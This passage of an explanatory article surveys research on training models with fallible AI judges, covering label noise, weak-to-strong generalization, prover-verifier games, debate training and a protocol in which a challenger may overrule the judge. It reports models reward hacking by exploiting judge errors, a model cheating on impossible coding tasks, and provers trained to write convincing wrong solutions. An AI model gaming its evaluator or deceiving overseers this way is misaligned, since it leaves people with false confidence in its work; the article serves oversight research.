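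|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 60% | 2% |
| 2 | 73% | 60% | 13% |
| 4 | 92% | 60% | 32% |
| 6 | 99% | 60% | 39% |

The judge would still score 98% if the overseer repeated the original test, because only the model's answers have changed. An overseer who saw only the judge's approval rate would think the model had learned to solve nearly every problem.

In the example, all the damage occurs on questions the model can't solve, because it can earn reward on them only through the judge's mistakes. Real models behave somewhat like this. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete.

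Training can also make a model less accurate. If the judge approved 90% of right answers but a higher share of one kind of wrong answer, the wrong kind would get more reward on average, and the model would gradually switch to it even on questions it could solve. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, which has the same effect as stopping after fewer rounds. Without an answer key, they can't easily tell when to stop, because the reward keeps rising even as accuracy falls.

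A model can't learn to exploit random errors. If the judge misjudges any answer with 2% probability, independently each time, right answers get an average reward of 0.98 and every kind of wrong answer gets 0.02. With a random error rate of e, the average reward for right answers is 1 − 2e higher than for wrong ones, so training favours right answers whenever e is below one half, though it needs more data as e approaches one half.

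### The dispute over noisy labels

*AGI Ruin* is a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a model that learns faithfully from their ratings will learn the errors too. If the model then becomes very good at maximising the ratings, he expects the result to be fatal.

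Neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when the training data contain twenty noisy labels for every correct one. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a fictional optimist and pessimist, the optimist raises this as an objection, asking why biased human ratings wouldn't likewise cause only a small loss of performance.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on correctly labelled images plus copies of those images with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised more than 90% of handwritten digits in a correctly labelled test set. With ten random labels for every correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

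These results are possible because the right label is still the most common, so a network that has seen enough examples can pick it out. With ten digits, about ten of the hundred random labels are correct by chance, so an image of a 3 gets the label "3" about 11 times in 101 and each other label about 10 times. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy, given unlimited data, if the probability of a noisy label is below (K − 1)/K for K options. This limit is 50% for two options and 90% for ten.

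Noise increases the amount of data required. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits when each came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

They also tried biased noise, in which some wrong labels were more common than others. This made little difference until the most common wrong label was as common as the right one, when accuracy fell to around half. Even this noise depended only on which digit an image showed.

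Yudkowsky is concerned with a different kind of error. Suppose raters label most sevens as "7" but usually label a seven with a bar through it as "4". The wrong label is then the most common one for a recognisable group of images. A network trained on these labels will learn to classify barred sevens as fours, and more data from the same raters will only increase its confidence in that label. Rolnick and colleagues state that they assume random rather than adversarial noise, so their results don't contradict this part of the argument.

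The experiments don't test the rest of Yudkowsky's argument either. A model that merely copies a 2% error rate loses two points of accuracy, the small loss the optimist expects. In the worked example, the error rate rose to 39% because the model could choose its answers and training favoured those the judge got wrong. An image classifier can't do this because the experimenter picks the images. Experiments on digits also can't show whether the outcome would be fatal, since that depends partly on what the model can do and how hard it optimises.

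### Strong models with weak supervisors

A direct comparison needs labels that have the same error rate but different kinds of error. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made one at OpenAI as part of a larger study of how strong models learn from weak ones. The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the supervisor.
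2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's answers to new questions.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to show the best result one could expect. This is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In an image experiment, for example, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%, while the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 42%.

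The researchers compared kinds of error using true-or-false versions of science questions. When they built the supervisor so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's answers, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the reproducible supervisor's answers. The student came close to that supervisor's original accuracy, which means training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

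A more extreme version added the supervisor's verdict to every question the student received. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. These experiments support Yudkowsky's claim about what a learner picks up, at least when the supervisor's errors are easy to predict.

#### How much of the gap students recovered

In the main experiments the supervisors were ordinary small models, whose errors are harder to imitate. The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by amounts that varied with the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the student and supervisor were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. On predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%. This last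 task is the most relevant because developers use such predictions as rewards.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because it already knows some of what the supervisor gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%, and attributes such gains to the two models' complementary knowledge.

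Burns and colleagues tried to make more use of this knowledge by mixing the student's own opinion into its training labels. The student's target becomes

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% but the student thinks the answer is yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the typical gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did little when the supervisor's verdict was part of the question, where the gap recovered was still under 5%.

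The students still copied many errors. On the language questions, a mid-sized student agreed with roughly 90% of its supervisor's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student with those agreement rates gets 34 of every 100 questions wrong, including 28 that the supervisor also got wrong. Imitation doesn't explain all 28, because the student would have missed some of these questions even with perfect labels.

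Training for longer made the student copy more of the supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping at the peak recovered another 15 points of the gap, but an overseer can't find that peak without an answer key.

It is unclear whether more capable models will copy more of a weak supervisor's mistakes or fewer. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. But *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) reports that larger image classifiers reproduced systematic labelling errors more than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating people, and list this as one of the main reasons their experiment may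 be too optimistic.

The experiment also leaves out reward hacking, because the student learned from a fixed list of labels and was never rewarded for an answer the supervisor mistakenly liked. Calculating the gap requires an answer key, so nobody can confirm that a student has recovered it on questions that people can't mark. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about any plan to train on easy tasks and rely on the model to do well on hard ones.

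#### Improving the supervisor with debate

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to give the student better labels. Two copies of a strong model, Qwen-14B, debated each question for three turns. The researchers trained four copies of a weaker model, Qwen-7B, to answer correctly after reading a debate, and gave each copy different debates. They then averaged the four copies' predictions and trained Qwen-14B on the averages.

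| Questions | Supervisor | Student, ordinary labels | Student, labels made with debate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Reading (BoolQ) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Common sense (CosmosQA) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Preferred replies (AnthropicHH) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

Debate added about one point of accuracy or less. The gains look larger when measured by the gap recovered, for example from 44% to 76% on the science questions, because the gaps are only two to four points wide. On the preferred replies, even the ceiling is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the 70% of the gap that the student recovered means very little. As in the experiments on debate without training, the debaters themselves did not learn from the verdicts.

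### Retraining the judge as the source improves

If training changes the source, an obvious response is to keep updating the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. Before each problem, the prover receives one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the sneaky role a wrong solution that convinces it. Each round has two stages:

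1. Train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a balanced mixture from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover with rewards that depend on its role, on whether the solution is correct, and on how convincing the verifier finds it.

A prover in the helpful role always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is, so it can't gain by fooling the verifier. Convincing the verifier increases the reward only when the prover has done what its role requires.

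In the theory behind this, the verifier moves first and expects the prover to respond as well as it can. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if provers could compute any function, a stable outcome exists exactly when it is possible for the helpful prover to always write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while no prover can make the verifier accept a wrong one. Real models only approximate this ideal case.

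Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although no people took part in the training. A prover trained only to get the right answer was more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions were hard for people to check. The researchers call the accuracy lost in exchange for clearer solutions a "legibility tax".

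However, people got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. The training taught one model both to explain clearly and to deceive well, and only its assigned role determined which it did. The method also needs an answer key at both stages. Without one, the overseer would have to train the verifier on its own verdicts or those of another fallible judge.

### Training debaters

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, describes training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The training used no answer key and kept the judge fixed. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge alone solved 67% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

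The study compared three kinds of training. In the first, the model, called Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the second, a second copy of the model, called Bob, criticised the solution before the judge decided, using at most 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, Bob's was the remaining share, and the same model learned from both roles. In the third, an answer key replaced the judge, to show the best result one could expect.

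| Training | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate scored 74.7, compared with 72.6 for ordinary AI feedback and 77.3 for the answer key, so it recovered 45% of the gap between them. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than ordinary AI feedback's, but says this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

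The results after the peak are more important. Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell, as one would expect from reward hacking. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. An overseer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than one that reaches the peak and then declines.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If the judge approves TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN right ones, the coefficient is

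(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

In the worked example at the start of this section, it falls from 0.96 to 0.12 over six rounds. In the experiment, it fell steadily under ordinary AI feedback and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

Some of this stability may have come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. In preliminary tests, adding a critic that did not learn alongside Alice worked no better than ordinary AI feedback.

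#### Weaker judges and dishonest debaters

The researchers also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. Ordinary AI feedback failed sooner with this weaker judge. Debate helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob's critique helped more. With the reply, the model became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, which may explain why Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, since their judges could check objections for themselves.

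In another test, Alice had instructions to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but she got more reward for solving the problems, and her accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as without the instructions. When Bob also had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's peak accuracy was similar. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. Training can override such instructions, so they are a poor substitute for a dishonest tendency that the model has learned.

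The rewards also overrode Bob's instructions. Most versions of Bob were told to confirm correct solutions, but he earned a higher reward whenever the judge ruled against Alice. By late in training he rarely conceded.

#### What still went wrong

Debate moved some of the reward hacking from Alice to Bob. Without word limits, Bob exploited the judge and soon won on almost every problem. The researchers expect this result from debate training unless developers restrict the players. Word limits prevented it, but they also kept Bob from fully explaining complicated errors. Even with a limit, Bob often misled the weakened judge.

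Bob learned to classify solutions well when the researchers used an answer key to reward him, so he didn't lack the knowledge. But he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too reluctant to change its mind. In either case, a critic can know that an answer is wrong and still fail to convince the judge.

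Models seemed to learn to exploit the judge's errors more easily than they learned mathematics. Rewards on training problems and new problems differed less with an AI judge than with the answer key, and reward hacking developed faster with only a fifth of the training problems. The researchers' explanation is that a model may be able to exploit the same weakness in a judge on every problem, while mathematical skills apply to fewer problems. If so, a few exploitable questions in a large training set could affect a model's behaviour on all the others.

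Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up reward hacking, and making Alice write numbered steps lowered her accuracy. The paper also describes an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training on easier problems raised accuracy but made the model exploit the judge more. The paper suggests that those problems were too easy for the model, but two experiments with opposite results don't settle whether debate usually reduces reward hacking.

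A program could check the answers to all of these problems. On questions of value or research strategy, a judge may find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones, and a model could also learn to exploit the biases measured in human judges.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

Debate training works only if the judge tends to reach the right verdict once it has heard both sides. Another protocol is designed for a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, Bob argues that it is false, and the judge answers the simple questions on which the argument finally depends. Bob has an additional power:

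1. He chooses a set of questions that make up no more than a fraction ε of some reference distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily ask.
2. Whenever the debate puts one of these questions to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of replacements.

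Suppose ε is 2%, and Alice defends a false claim about a drug. Her argument relies on the judge's wrong answers to questions about one statistical method, and these questions make up 0.5% of the total. Bob can put them all in his set and correct the answers, so Alice loses. The overseer doesn't have to discover that the judge misunderstands the method, because Bob has a reason to find out.

Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice can lose even when her claim is true if her evidence depends on too few questions. Suppose she has five separate pieces of evidence, each enough to prove her claim. If each depends on a different 1% of the questions, Bob's allowance lets him remove only two, and she wins. If each depends on a different 0.3%, he can remove all five, and she loses. Alice's defeat therefore doesn't show that her claim is false. An overseer could run a second debate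 in which she defends the opposite claim, and leave the question open if she loses both.

Training with this rule would remove the reward for finding the judge's mistakes, as long as Bob can also find them and they fit within his allowance.

#### Which questions count toward the limit

Whether the judge's mistakes fit within Bob's limit depends on the reference distribution. In the worked example, answers the judge wrongly approves make up 2% of the model's answers before training and 39% afterwards. If the limit is measured on the original answers, 2% is enough for Bob to overrule every mistaken approval. If it is measured on the answers after training, he needs 39%, and Alice could prove very little with a limit that high.

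Ordinary questions therefore seem the better reference, but an overseer may not know their distribution well enough to enforce the limit. The overseer could instead use the questions that trained debaters ask, but the judge may be wrong on far more than 2% of those.

Another objection to using a broad distribution is that Bob could overwrite all the judge's answers on a specialised subject. Suppose the judge could solve the halting problem, which means telling whether any given computer program will ever stop. No general method can do this. If Alice wants to show that one particular program stops, Bob can overwrite the judge's answers about that program and every related one, because together they are a small enough fraction of all programs to fall within his limit. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the judge. Similarly, if questions about a rare disease make up less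 than ε of ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them.

The objection depends on Bob seeing the claim before he chooses his set, as he does in the most practical version of the protocol. Making him choose before he sees the claim would prevent him from targeting it. But he might then use his allowance on questions that many arguments depend on, and leave the mistake that matters in this debate uncorrected. Measuring ε separately for each subject would protect Alice better, if the overseer had reason to believe the judge is reliable in each subject.

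#### Choosing ε and enforcing it

If ε is smaller than the judge's true error rate, false claims can win because Bob can't correct all the mistakes they rely on. If ε is too large, many true claims lose. Expert answers can help set ε only where experts do better than the judge. As a fallback, the overseer can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This gives as much protection as possible while keeping the system useful, but it doesn't show that the judge's error rate is below ε.

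Bob also can't write down his whole set because there are too many possible questions, so the overseer can save a copy of Bob after he has seen the claim and ask the copy, one question at a time, whether it would overrule the judge. Resetting the copy after each question prevents it from adjusting its later answers to its earlier ones. To check the limit, the overseer tests the copy on a random sample of questions from the reference distribution. In a sample of 1,000, the copy will overrule the judge about 20 times if its rate is 2% and about 40 times if its rate is 4%.

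This requires Bob to know, before the debate begins, which of the judge's answers he will want to replace. Letting him decide as the argument develops would be easier, but the overseer would then have to divide Bob's allowance among the argument's branches, and the same question to the judge may come up in more than one branch. Real debaters also have limited computing power, so Bob can correct only the errors he can find and describe. It is not yet clear how much of the guarantee then remains.
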